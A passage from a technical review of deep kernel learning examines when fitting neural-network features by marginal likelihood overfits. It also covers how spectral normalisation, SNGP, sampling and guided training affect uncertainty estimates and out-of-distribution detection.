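| Correlation $r$ | Determinant term $-\frac12\log\lvert\hat A\rvert$ | Fitted $\sigma_f^2$, equal targets | $\mathcal{L}$, equal targets | Fitted $\sigma_f^2$, opposite targets | $\mathcal{L}$, opposite targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
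| 0 | −0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 1.96 | −0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 1.43 | 9.09 | −1.43 |
| 0.99 | 1.61 | 0.50 | 2.30 | 50 | −2.30 |

The determinant term favours high correlation in both cases, as Ober and colleagues say. But for opposite targets, the fitted signal variance rises to 50, and the resulting loss of 3.91 outweighs the gain of 1.61 from the high correlation. Wilson and colleagues are therefore right that a data-fit term remains and that the marginal likelihood does not simply push all the points together.

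That doesn't make the original claim true, though. When the two targets are equal, $\mathcal{L}$ keeps rising until $r=1$. A plain GP can take only limited advantage of this, because its one length scale also sets the correlation for every other pair of points, including pairs with opposite targets. A flexible network can move each input separately, so it can bring inputs with similar targets together and move the others apart. Ober and colleagues' argument assumes that the kernel has enough degrees of freedom, so the observation that plain GPs avoid huge length scales does not count against it.

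### Ten coin flips

As an extreme example, suppose we label each of ten different inputs by tossing a coin, with 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and get five of each. The inputs can't help predict the labels, so a sensible GP treats the labels as independent. With the noise ratio still at 0.01, its $\mathcal{L}$ is 0.

Now take a network that is flexible enough to map the five heads to one feature vector and the five tails to another, far away. Points in the same group have correlation 1 and points in different groups have correlation 0. The matrix $\hat A$ then has two eigenvalues of 5.01 and eight of 0.01, the fitted signal variance is 0.20, and

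$$\mathcal{L} = 4\,(\log 5.01 + \log 100) \approx 24.9.$$

So the labels are about 60 billion times more probable under the GP that has memorised them than under the GP that treats them as noise. Lowering the noise ratio to 0.0001 raises $\mathcal{L}$ to 43. The memorising hybrid's error bars are also far too narrow. If a new input falls in the heads group, the hybrid predicts 0.998 with a standard deviation of 0.05, but the true label is −1 half the time.

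The marginal likelihood averages only over functions drawn from the GP, with the network's weights fixed at a single best setting. The objective does not penalize the search for that setting. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) make this point more generally in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*. Any likelihood is the marginal likelihood of some other model, so a wide enough search can overfit either one. A prior concentrated on one badly overfitted solution can generate little except the training data, so it is "simple" in the relevant sense and has a high marginal likelihood.

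Lotfi and colleagues use a small network as the mean function of a GP in their demonstration. Iwata and Ghahramani proposed this design in 2017, arguing that Bayesian inference can help alleviate overfitting. The log-determinant doesn't depend on the mean function, so the complexity penalty has no direct influence on the network. When Lotfi and colleagues trained the network through the marginal likelihood, it overfitted, and the predictions outside the range of the training data were poor and overconfident.

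In their 2025 reply, Wilson and colleagues concede most of this. They accept that the marginal likelihood can be misaligned with performance on new data, and they list overfitting through ignored uncertainty as one of the ways. They defend the method mainly on practical grounds, arguing that maximising a complicated objective over many parameters always takes care and that deep kernel learning has worked in many applications. The reply contains no new experiments, so the evidence on how often the problem occurs comes mostly from the 2021 paper.

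### Two hundred points on a curve

Ober and colleagues first fitted a standard test problem with one input and 200 data points. Their network had two hidden layers of 100 and 50 units and two output features, or about 5,400 weights. This is smaller than the 2015 paper recommended for a dataset of this size. They trained the hybrid for 10,000 steps, using all the data at each step.

The plain squared-exponential GP gave a smooth curve with no sign of overfitting. The hybrid's curve was jagged and extrapolated wildly. A plain network with the same layers and training schedule was trained to minimise squared error. It overfitted a little, but less than the hybrid did, so adding the GP made the overfitting worse.

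The details fit the proposed mechanism. Over five random initialisations, the data-fit terms settled near −100, the value the proposition requires, and the complexity terms accounted for most of the differences in the final marginal likelihood. In the jagged fit, the correlation between any two points on the axis was close to 1, and fits with less correlation had lower marginal likelihoods. Training was also unstable, with large spikes in the objective, and different initialisations produced different curves. When Ober and colleagues kept only a subset of the points, the overfitting became substantially worse. This is a toy problem that a plain GP already solves, so it shows that the failure can happen but is weaker evidence of how common it is.

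### Higher marginal likelihood, worse predictions

Ober and colleagues ran five tabular regression benchmarks, which are closer to real use. Two are small: Boston (house prices) has about 455 training examples and Energy (heating loads of buildings) has about 690, while the networks have roughly 3,000 weights. They averaged results over 20 random splits. The table gives the final training objective per training example, which is the log marginal likelihood or a lower bound on it, and the average log-likelihood per test example. Higher is better in every column.

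| Model | Boston, objective | Boston, test | Energy, objective | Energy, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GP | −1.66 | −0.33 | −0.07 | 0.15 |
| Hybrid, all data at every step | 2.47 | −67.55 | 3.01 | −2.63 |
| Hybrid, random batches of 32 | 0.47 | −1.12 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Network alone, all data at every step | | −132.41 | | −0.04 |
| Network alone, random batches of 32 | | −5.61 | | 0.62 |

The hybrid with the highest marginal likelihood on each dataset had by far the worst test score of the three GP models. On Boston its training error was 0.00 and its test error 0.41, in units of the targets' standard deviation. Moderately wrong predictions with very narrow error bars are enough to produce a test log-likelihood of −68. For example, a prediction that misses by 0.41 with a stated standard deviation of 0.035 scores about −66.

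A network with a GP head can do worse than an ordinary network, but it doesn't always. When the hybrid was trained on all the data at every step, its test log-likelihood was lower than the ordinary network's on Energy and on two of the larger datasets, Power and Protein, but higher on Boston and on Kin40K, a larger robot-arm dataset.

On Boston, the plain GP had a better test log-likelihood than every deep model, and its error (0.37) was close to the best of theirs (0.34). On Energy, the hybrid with random batches had a much lower error than the plain GP (0.04 against 0.20). A learned feature extractor can therefore help on 690 examples, at least if something other than the marginal likelihood limits overfitting. All the deep models in the table also had a small weight decay, a standard regulariser, but it did not prevent the very poor results in the second row.

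### Faces and photographs

A hybrid ought to do best on images, because plain kernels work poorly on pixels. Ober and colleagues used 20,000 photographs of faces to predict age, and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 to predict one of ten classes. Both tasks used an 18-layer network with ten output features, and the hybrids used an approximate GP with 1,000 inducing points.

On faces, the results at first seem to strongly favour the hybrid. The plain network had a test log-likelihood of −48.7, while the hybrid with a pretrained and then fine-tuned network had −4.7 and a slightly lower error (0.38 against 0.40). On CIFAR-10, the hybrid improved the log-likelihood from −2.05 to −1.13 and the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.18 to 0.15, at the same 79% accuracy. Training the hybrid jointly from random weights worked less well, with a log-likelihood of −6.9 on faces and only 63% accuracy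 on CIFAR-10.

The researchers then increased the batch size and kept everything else essentially the same. If the marginal likelihood protects against overfitting, optimising it with less noise should do no harm. The table gives test log-likelihoods without data augmentation, averaged over three runs. The plain network in the first row had as much extra training as the hybrids.

| Model | Faces, batch 100 | Faces, batch 200 | CIFAR-10, batch 100 | CIFAR-10, batch 500 |
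|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | −53.7 | −48.5 | −2.30 | −2.88 |
| GP on frozen network | −7.6 | −5.4 | −1.14 | −1.07 |
| GP with fine-tuned network | −4.7 | −10.4 | −1.13 | −1.45 |

With larger batches, the fine-tuned hybrid's training objective on faces improved from 1.03 to 1.43 per example, but its test log-likelihood got worse and fell below that of the frozen hybrid, which has a lower training objective. This ordering is weak evidence on faces because the frozen hybrid's test log-likelihood of −5.4 has a standard error of 4.8. The reversal is clear on CIFAR-10, where the standard errors are around 0.01.

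On faces, the plain network scores ten times worse than the hybrid largely because of how its spread was set. A network trained on squared error doesn't produce a spread, so one has to be supplied, and the scores show that it came from the training errors. These were 0.04, a tenth of the test errors. A Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.04 and typical errors of 0.40 scores about −48, which accounts for nearly all of the network's result. If the spread had come from held-out images and matched the test error of 0.40, the same network would have scored about −0.50, far better than any hybrid in the table. The GP head only partly repaired a bad noise estimate, and a few hundred held-out labels would have repaired it better.

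Data augmentation, which adds randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the training images, narrows the gap further. On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 100, the plain network scored −0.70 and the fine-tuned hybrid −0.64, and both had an ECE of 0.09. At a batch size of 500, the fine-tuned hybrid dropped to −0.84 while the frozen one stayed at −0.67.

Classification has no exact marginal likelihood, so the proof about the data-fit term doesn't apply, but Ober and colleagues expect the same mechanism. An ordinary softmax loss approaches zero once the network separates the classes, and then has little room to improve. The hybrid's bound also contains a log-determinant, evaluated at the inducing points, which can keep improving as the network pushes points together. On 5,000 handwritten digits, starting from the same pretrained network, the jointly trained hybrid overfitted significantly. The hybrid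 with a frozen network had the worst training loss of the three models and, by a small margin, the best test accuracy.

### Random batches and frozen networks

Ober and colleagues conclude that deep kernel learning works in practice largely because people train it on small random batches, whose noisy gradients act as a regulariser. The most striking support comes from Boston, where random batches improved the test log-likelihood from −68 to −1.1. That comparison isn't clean, because on the two small datasets the full-data hybrid used an exact GP and the random-batch hybrid used 100 inducing points. On the three larger datasets both versions used 1,000 inducing points, and random batches still improved the test log-likelihood from −1.86 to −1.29 on Protein, from −0.02 to 0.16 on Power and from 1.33 to 1.73 on Kin40K.

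This is an awkward defence of the marginal likelihood. On four of the five datasets, training with random batches gave a lower objective but better predictions, so the remedy works by optimising the objective less well. It also adds the batch size as a setting to tune, presumably on validation data. With 100 labelled examples, a batch of 100 is the whole dataset and offers no protection. Wilson and colleagues disagree that random batches are usually necessary, and say that full-data training regularly performs well, including on small datasets that grow one example at a time. Both claims could be true for different networks and learning rates, and a user with 200 examples has no easy way to know in advance which one applies.

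Freezing the network is the simplest remedy. In the image experiments, this left about a dozen settings to choose by marginal likelihood, and people generally agree that the method mostly works with so few. But on faces, the pretrained network had already fitted its training images to within 0.04, so the GP on top used features that made the task look almost noise-free. Its test log-likelihood of −7.6 was better than the network's but still very bad. Freezing makes most sense when the network learned its features from other data.

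### Averaging over the weights

If the problem comes from choosing a single setting of the weights, the principled fix is to average over many settings. Only rather special weights memorise the ten coin flips, so they count for much less when averaged with all the settings that don't.

Ober and colleagues tried this on the 200-point curve with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that draws samples of the weights and kernel settings in proportion to their posterior probability. The overfitting disappeared. The error bars were narrow near the observations and wider than even the plain GP's outside the data. The same held on the reduced version of the dataset, where the ordinary hybrid had overfitted worst. The method needs the gradient over the entire dataset at every step, so they couldn't use it for 20,000 faces. This is much less of a problem with a few hundred examples, although the run on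 the curve still took more than 200,000 gradient evaluations.

For the images they used a sampler that needs less computation. It adds scaled random noise to ordinary batch training and keeps a collection of weights along the way. They were cautious about its accuracy, but it greatly improved the hybrid on faces, lowering its test error to 0.16 and raising its log-likelihood to 0.42. The plain network, sampled in the same way, reached the same error and a log-likelihood of 0.39, so nearly all of the improvement came from the sampling rather than the GP. On CIFAR-10 the sampled hybrid had a log-likelihood of −1.11 and the sampled network −1.89, but the hybrid had already reached −1.13 without sampling. Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, a doctoral thesis that expands on these experiments, concludes that it is better to be as "fully Bayesian"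 as possible. However, predictions then need one pass for every sampled network, and needing only a single pass was one of the attractions of a GP head.

Dropout gives a rougher average but takes less computation. *Calibrating Deep Convolutional Gaussian Processes* (Tran, Bonilla and colleagues, 2018) found that existing hybrids were poorly calibrated. With a network of 150 convolutional layers on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photographs in 100 classes, Bradshaw and colleagues' hybrid was underconfident and the 2016 variational version of deep kernel learning was overconfident. Tran and colleagues instead replaced the GP with a linear model on random features, which approximates a kernel with a finite set of randomly chosen functions. They then applied Monte Carlo dropout, at a rate of 0.5, to the network's filters and the linear model's weights.

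The new hybrid was considerably better than the older ones on error, likelihood and calibration across several sizes of training set. But an ordinary network that also used Monte Carlo dropout and had no GP performed about as well, and the hybrid had only a marginal advantage in error and likelihood in some configurations. When Tran and colleagues added dropout to the filters of Bradshaw and colleagues' hybrid, its calibration improved too. They write that GPs "cannot cure the issues of miscalibration" in convolutional networks. Like the sampled faces, their results indicate that the GP adds less than its reputation suggests once the network's weights have some uncertainty of their own.

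### Scoring only the later predictions

Lotfi and colleagues keep a single setting of the weights and change the objective. The log marginal likelihood splits into a sum of predictions, each made after seeing the data points before it:

$$\log p(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

In the running example with targets of 1 at $x=0$ and $x=1$, a length scale of 1 and noise variance of 0.1, the first term is −1.42 and the second is −0.92. The first term scores the prior alone and would be −1.42 for any length scale. Only the second reflects how well the model predicts after learning. The conditional marginal likelihood drops the first $m-1$ terms.

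The reason for dropping them is underfitting. A flexible kernel may predict badly from five examples and very well from a hundred, and the ordinary marginal likelihood counts the early failures as heavily as the later successes. It can therefore favour a stiffer kernel that starts better and ends worse. Lotfi and colleagues expected the effect to be largest on small datasets, since with more data the evidence for good settings overwhelms the early terms. (Plain GPs can also get their settings wrong on very few points: in the same paper, the marginal likelihood overestimated the length scale, particularly below 20 examples.)

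They tested the idea on deep kernel learning with the cutoff at 90% of the training data, so with 200 examples the objective would score about the last 20. On tabular regression with few training examples, the conditional version predicted better than the ordinary one, and the gap closed as the training set grew. The conditional version also did better on two transfer tasks, recognising characters from a different dataset and estimating head poses of people not in the training set. These results are averages over ten random initialisations, and they are the most direct evidence for a remedy on small data. The group that produced them includes Andrew Gordon Wilson, the first author of the 2015 paper.

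The conditional version does not prevent memorisation, as Lotfi and colleagues point out, because the network's weights are still trained on all the targets, including the held-out ones. In the coin-flip example, suppose the objective scores one label after conditioning on the other nine. The memorising network gives that label a log-likelihood of about 2.1, while the GP that treats the labels as independent gives it about −1.4. Each scored label therefore favours memorising by about 3.5. An experimenter could instead keep some labels out of training entirely, which is ordinary validation.

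### Training on the predictive distribution

*Scalable Deep Basis Kernel Gaussian Processes* (Zhu, Yuchi and Xie, 2026) proposes the most recent remedy and describes the problem more precisely. It studies kernels of the form $k(x,x') = \sum_{i=1}^{r}\phi_i(x)\phi_i(x')$, where a network computes the $r$ functions $\phi_i$. Bayesian last layers and deep kernel learning with inducing points both use kernels of this form.

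They ask which kernel would maximise the marginal likelihood on average if we could draw the targets many times at the same inputs. Let $\mu$ be the vector of true function values, and let the noise variance $\sigma^2$ be constant. The best covariance for the targets is their true second moment, $\mu\mu^\top + \sigma^2 I$, so the best kernel matrix is $\mu\mu^\top$, which has rank one. A GP with this kernel matrix has learned the correct function, and its prior allows only multiples of that function at these inputs.

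The predicted mean can be excellent, but the error bars are nearly useless. All that remains uncertain is a single multiplier, and the posterior variance at a new input is

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = \frac{\sigma^2\,\mu(x_*)^2}{\sum_n \mu(x_n)^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

With 200 training points, squared function values that average 1, and a noise variance of 0.1, the posterior variance is 0.0005 wherever the function equals 1. It is zero wherever the function crosses zero, no matter how far away the nearest observation is.

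Real training is worse because it has only one draw of the targets. Lotfi and colleagues point out that optimising the covariance matrix without constraints gives the empirical covariance of the data, $yy^\top$. This matrix also has rank one, and it includes the noise in the labels as well as the signal. No network reaches that limit exactly, but the example with ten coin flips comes close.

Zhu and colleagues also show that when the noise varies from input to input, the model's single noise variance settles near an average, so predictions are overconfident where the data are noisy and underconfident where they are clean.

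Their alternative is to score each training target under the full predictive distribution, which adds the noise variance to the function's variance, as at test time. They also add a penalty that keeps the distribution over the last-layer weights near its prior, and another that encourages the prior variance to be similar across inputs, which works against the collapse to rank one.

At least one of their two variants had the best or second-best negative log-likelihood (NLL) on each of ten tabular datasets. On the Pol dataset, their variant with inducing points reached −2.98, against −1.70 for deep kernel learning trained on the usual variational bound. Most of that gain does not depend on the new kernels, because deep kernel learning had already reached −2.96 with a predictive objective from 2020. Point predictions changed little and were occasionally worse.

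The smallest of these ten training sets had 12,000 examples, so the benchmark gives no direct evidence about sets of a few hundred. The new kernels also did best on a synthetic one-dimensional test with as few as 500 points, but its noise varied strongly with the input, which suits an objective designed to capture such noise. Scoring the predictive distribution still leaves an incentive to memorise, because the targets it scores are the training targets. Zhu and colleagues dealt with this in the usual way. They applied weight decay to the network, chose the stopping point by the NLL on validation data, and tuned the remaining settings on the same data.

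## Does distance between features reveal unfamiliar inputs?

Validation data can show that a hybrid overfits, but they usually come from the same source as the training data, so they provide little evidence about how it handles unfamiliar kinds of input. The hybrid relies on the assumption that the features of such inputs lie far from those of the training data.

The example with one observation shows how this can fail. With a data point at $x = 0$, the plain GP had a variance of 1.00 at $x = 3$. Suppose a network maps $x = 3$ to a feature only 0.1 away from the feature of $x = 0$. The kernel value then rises from 0.01 to 0.995, the mean becomes 0.90, and the variance falls to $1 - 0.99/1.1 \approx 0.10$. The hybrid's variance at $x = 3$ is therefore almost as low as the 0.09 at $x = 0$, the only input in its training data.

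Distance between features can fail to reveal unfamiliar inputs because of feature collapse, in which a network maps them close to familiar ones. Ordinary training encourages collapse, because a classifier only needs features that separate its own classes. A network that tells cats from dogs can ignore everything else about a photograph, so a fox may end up among the dogs. Training the network with the marginal likelihood makes collapse worse, because the log-determinant term favors high correlations. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two clusters of points in a plane, one for each class. An unconstrained network squeezed the plane into a line and mapped a point from an empty region onto one of the clusters.

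### Distance awareness

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls a model distance aware if its uncertainty grows with the distance between an input and the training data. A squared-exponential GP on the raw inputs has this property, but an ordinary classifier does not, because its confidence depends on an input's distance from the boundary between classes. This is why the classifier with score $2x$ became more certain as the input moved away from the training data.

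Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, also argue that good uncertainty estimates require distance awareness. Suppose the labels outside the training domain could follow any distribution, including the worst one for the model. For the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and similar scores, the best strategy is then to keep the usual prediction inside the domain and give every class equal probability outside it. A model can follow this strategy only if it can estimate whether an input belongs to the domain. They acknowledge that the worst-case assumption is pessimistic. For example, if a classifier with a class for trucks receives a photograph of a pickup truck from outside the training domain, equal probabilities would discard a sensible answer.

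A GP head is distance aware in feature space. To make the whole hybrid distance aware, the network also has to preserve distances approximately. Writing $h(x)$ for the features of $x$, the usual requirement is

$$L_1 \|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2 \|x - x'\|, \qquad 0 < L_1 < L_2.$$

The lower bound prevents collapse. With $L_1 = 0.5$, the features of $x = 0$ and $x = 3$ would be at least 1.5 apart, and the variance at $x = 3$ would be at least 0.90. The upper bound stops a tiny change to the input, such as slight noise in a photograph, from moving the features far.

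### How a network gets both bounds

The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Spectral normalisation estimates this norm for each weight matrix after every training step, and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a chosen limit $c$. By itself, this gives only the upper bound, since a matrix of zeros also satisfies the limit but maps every input to the same point.

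Residual connections provide the lower bound. A residual block adds its input to the output of a small network $r$, giving $x + r(x)$. If $r$ can stretch distances by at most a factor $\alpha$, the triangle inequality gives

$$\|x + r(x) - x' - r(x')\| \;\ge\; \|x - x'\| - \|r(x) - r(x')\| \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\|x - x'\|.$$

The same argument gives an upper bound of $(1+\alpha)\|x - x'\|$. For $B$ blocks in a row, the factors multiplying $\|x - x'\|$ become $(1-\alpha)^B$ in the lower bound and $(1+\alpha)^B$ in the upper bound. The lower bound is useful only if $\alpha$ is below 1 in every block.

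Even then, the guarantee is weak, because the theorem rules out exact collapse but still allows shrinkage that is just as bad in practice. With ten blocks and $\alpha = 0.5$, the network may shrink distances by a factor of 1,000 or stretch them by a factor of 58. The feature of $x = 3$ could then lie 0.003 from that of $x = 0$, much closer than in the collapsed example.

Image networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* that no function from a space with more dimensions to one with fewer can satisfy both bounds. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and van Amersfoort and colleagues' network reduces it to 640 features. It is therefore possible to change the photograph in many small steps, each in a direction that barely affects the features, and end up with a very different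 image but nearly the same feature vector. Smith and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding such pairs.

The other problem is that most researchers set the limit $c$ above 1 because this works better in practice, and the theorem then gives no lower bound. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used 3, the lowest value that did not significantly reduce accuracy. They also found that batch normalisation, a rescaling step inside most image networks, can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, and extended the constraint to cover it. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) warns that the need to tune $c$ carefully to balance accuracy against distance awareness may limit adoption.

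Smith and colleagues offer an explanation for why the constraint still helps. Image networks reduce dimension by dropping pixels from a processed image, which loses fine detail but keeps coarse structure. Under some conditions, a constrained residual block preserves the distance between blurred versions of two images, so images that differ in coarse structure stay apart. The proof requires the differences between images to be mostly coarse at every layer before a reduction, and Smith and colleagues doubt that this can be shown without further assumptions.

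With tabular data, a network can avoid reducing the dimension of its input. If there are eight inputs, every layer can be at least eight units wide, and every block can then have a residual connection. If a layer must reduce the dimension of its input, the skip connection needs a replacement that roughly preserves distances. *Distance Preserving Machine Learning for Uncertainty Aware Accelerator Capacitance Predictions* (2023) compares two such replacements, a spectrally normalised dense layer and a singular value decomposition.

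The choice of distance is harder to fix. The constraint uses distance between raw inputs, which means little for photographs. Networks are useful on photographs because they ignore most differences between pixels, and a tight constraint would interfere with this. Liu and colleagues reply that the two bounds together usually produce a meaningful distance, since the upper bound makes the features insensitive to meaningless noise. Only experiments can show whether this holds on a given dataset.

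### SNGP step by step

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP; Liu et al., 2020) combines this constraint with an approximate GP output layer. For classification, it works as follows.

1. Take an ordinary gradient step on a random batch, using the usual classification loss plus a small penalty on the output weights. The marginal likelihood plays no part, so there is no log-determinant to pull the features together.

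2. Apply spectral normalisation to the weights of the hidden layers.

3. Pass the features through a fixed random layer, $\phi(x) = \sqrt{2/D}\,\cos(W h(x) + b)$. The entries of $W$ come from a standard normal distribution and those of $b$ from a uniform one between 0 and $2\pi$, and training never changes either. The dot product $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x')$ approximates a squared-exponential kernel, and $\phi(x)$ is called a vector of random Fourier features. The GP head has now become a Bayesian last layer with $D$ features, and Liu and colleagues used 1,024.

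4. In the last pass over the training data, compute the uncertainty of the output weights with a Laplace approximation. This replaces their posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. For each class, the inverse covariance is
$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n(1-p_n)\,\phi(x_n)\phi(x_n)^\top,$$
where $p_n$ is the predicted probability of that class for training example $n$.

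5. For a new input, compute each class score's mean $\phi(x_*)^\top\beta$ from the trained output weights $\beta$, and its variance $\phi(x_*)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x_*)$. Then average the softmax over this normal distribution. Liu and colleagues used ten samples of the scores, which requires only one pass through the network.

Far from the data, the mean scores shrink towards zero and the variance rises towards 1, so the class probabilities even out. In the formula in step 4, an example that the network classifies with probability 0.99 contributes a weight of only 0.0099. If 200 such examples share the same features, the variance there is about $1/(1 + 1.98) \approx 0.34$, compared with 0.002 for 50,000 examples. The variance therefore differs much less between familiar and unfamiliar inputs when the dataset is small.

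### What the constraint and the GP each contribute

Liu and colleagues trained five versions of a 28-layer residual network on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and averaged the results over ten random seeds. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) on clean and artificially corrupted test images. To test out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, they used photographs of house numbers, which are easy to tell apart from CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 photographs, which are harder. They scored detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where higher is better.

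| Model | Accuracy | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | Detection, house numbers | Detection, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.0% | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 0.025 | 0.178 | 0.974 | 0.859 |
| GP layer only | 95.9% | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.976 | 0.887 |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.6% | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.964 | 0.888 |

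Either change alone was enough to detect nearly all the house numbers, but good calibration required both. A GP layer on an unconstrained network had a slightly higher ECE than the plain network on clean images and a clearly higher one on corrupted images. SNGP nearly matched the ensemble's calibration on corrupted images, but the ensemble remained better calibrated on clean ones.

The pattern was similar on a language task. Liu and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to recognise 150 kinds of request to a chatbot, with 150 example sentences each. They then mixed in 1,500 requests the chatbot does not handle. Adding only a GP layer raised the AUROC for spotting these requests from 0.897 to 0.941, but also raised the ECE from 0.024 to 0.075. SNGP had an AUROC of 0.969 and an ECE of 0.014. These results suggest that attaching a GP to a network is not enough to give better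 probabilities.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues applied the constraint to deep kernel learning with inducing points, partly because the variance from random features can shrink far from the data as the training set grows. They retrained two earlier hybrids on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 test images from photos of house numbers. The AUROC rose from 0.498, no better than guessing, to 0.959 for the 2016 variational version of deep kernel learning, and from 0.876 to 0.958 for Bradshaw and colleagues' hybrid.

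Much of this improvement may come from a change of architecture rather than from the constraint. The unconstrained hybrids used an older network without residual connections, while the constrained ones used a newer residual network. That newer network already had an AUROC of 0.932 with an ordinary softmax output and no constraint, so a fair estimate of what the GP and the constraint add is closer to the step from 0.932 to 0.958. An ensemble of five reached 0.967.

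### An independent test under gradual change

Most of the evidence so far comes from the inventors of the methods, and house numbers are a drastic change from photographs of animals and vehicles. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) studied gradual changes instead. They compared methods that need only one pass through the network, including SNGP, with ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, using increasingly corrupted images and simulated driving scenes in which the sun sank and the rain got heavier.

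Many of the methods do not output probabilities, so Postels and colleagues could not use ECE. They instead used AUROC to measure how well the uncertainty separates wrong predictions from correct ones. The two driving tasks require a label for every pixel.

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Street scenes, corrupted | Simulated driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
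| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| Feature density (DDU) | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |

Postels and colleagues write that SNGP is the only single-pass method that consistently beats the plain softmax, which is true on the three corrupted datasets. On simulated driving, the most realistic of the four datasets, SNGP and the softmax were level. The ensemble beat SNGP on all four, though only narrowly on street scenes.

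The DDU results in the last row of the table matter most for the premise. DDU also uses spectral normalisation, but it estimates uncertainty only from how densely the training features surround a new input. It did worse than the plain softmax on all four tasks, and worse than guessing on simulated driving. Postels and colleagues explain that features carry information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. For example, an image can have unusual lighting but be easy to classify, or look typical but fall between two classes. SNGP is less affected because its score also uses the predicted class probabilities.

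A stronger distance constraint did not reliably give better uncertainty estimates either. Postels and colleagues varied the constraint's strength for several methods trained on handwritten digits, then tested them on increasingly rotated digits. For the distance-based methods, the strength did not correlate strongly with either calibration or OOD detection. The researchers suspect that plain distance between images is the wrong measure, a problem the proofs leave unresolved.

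### A wide network as a guide

*Guided Deep Kernel Learning* (Achituve, Chechik and Fetaya, 2023) keeps the architecture and changes the training objective. It uses the fact that a network with random starting weights becomes a GP as its layers become infinitely wide, with a kernel that can be calculated directly. This GP has no trained weights, so it cannot collapse its features to suit the labels. Its error bars are good, but its predictions are often less accurate than a trained network's.

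At each training step, Achituve and colleagues split the training data at random into two parts. Both the wide-network GP and the hybrid condition on one part and predict each example in the other. The loss for one such example is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(y_* \mid f_*)\big] \;+\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(f_*) \,\|\, p(f_*)\big),$$

where $q$ is the hybrid's prediction and $p$ is the guide's. The first term rewards a good fit to the label. The second penalises the hybrid for straying from the guide, so being confident where the guide is uncertain becomes expensive. For example, suppose that the guide predicts a mean of 0.01 and a variance of 1.00 at some held-out point, and a collapsed hybrid predicts 0.90 and 0.10. The penalty, before multiplying by $\beta$, is about 1.1.

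Achituve and colleagues tested the methods on small datasets. On three tabular sets with at most about a thousand examples, the guided hybrid roughly matched the better of the ordinary hybrid and the wide-network GP on both error and test log-likelihood. The ordinary hybrid's log-likelihood on the Boston house prices was about −550. They also trained on 50 to 800 photographs from CIFAR-10. With 200 or more, the guided hybrid was the best calibrated on every measure, and with fewer it came second to the wide-network GP.

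In these experiments, the spectrally normalised hybrid from van Amersfoort and colleagues often did no better than ordinary deep kernel learning. When trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, both had an ECE of 0.03, while the guided hybrid had 0.01. However, the test images came from the training distribution, where spectral normalisation helps least. The guided hybrid's penalty applies only at training examples. It can correct the error bars in the gaps between them, but the loss includes no term for inputs of an entirely different kind.

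### Blood cells, plaques and heart tissue

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is useful in pathology, where a laboratory may send a model the wrong kind of slide. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (Meleti and Nirschl, 2026) compares a plain network, Monte Carlo dropout and SNGP. Meleti and Nirschl trained one 18-layer residual network from scratch on microscope images of white blood cells, and another on images of amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain. The table gives the AUROC for telling a model's own test images from images in other datasets, using the highest class probability as the confidence score.

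| Trained on | Unfamiliar images | Plain network | SNGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Blood cells from another laboratory | 0.957 | 0.981 |
| Blood cells | Amyloid plaques | 0.613 | 0.992 |
| Blood cells | Heart tissue | 0.386 | 1.000 |
| Amyloid plaques | Blood cells | 0.710 | 0.905 |
| Amyloid plaques | Colorectal tissue | 0.664 | 0.845 |
| Amyloid plaques | Amyloid plaques from another dataset | 0.464 | 0.448 |

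The plain blood-cell network was usually more confident about heart tissue than about blood cells, and SNGP fixed this completely. Dropout barely changed the plain network's scores for most pairs of datasets. But when the plaque model was given plaques from a different dataset, SNGP did slightly worse than the plain network, and both did worse than guessing. These two datasets were far more alike than any other pair, scoring 57 on a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, while every other pair scored at least 214.

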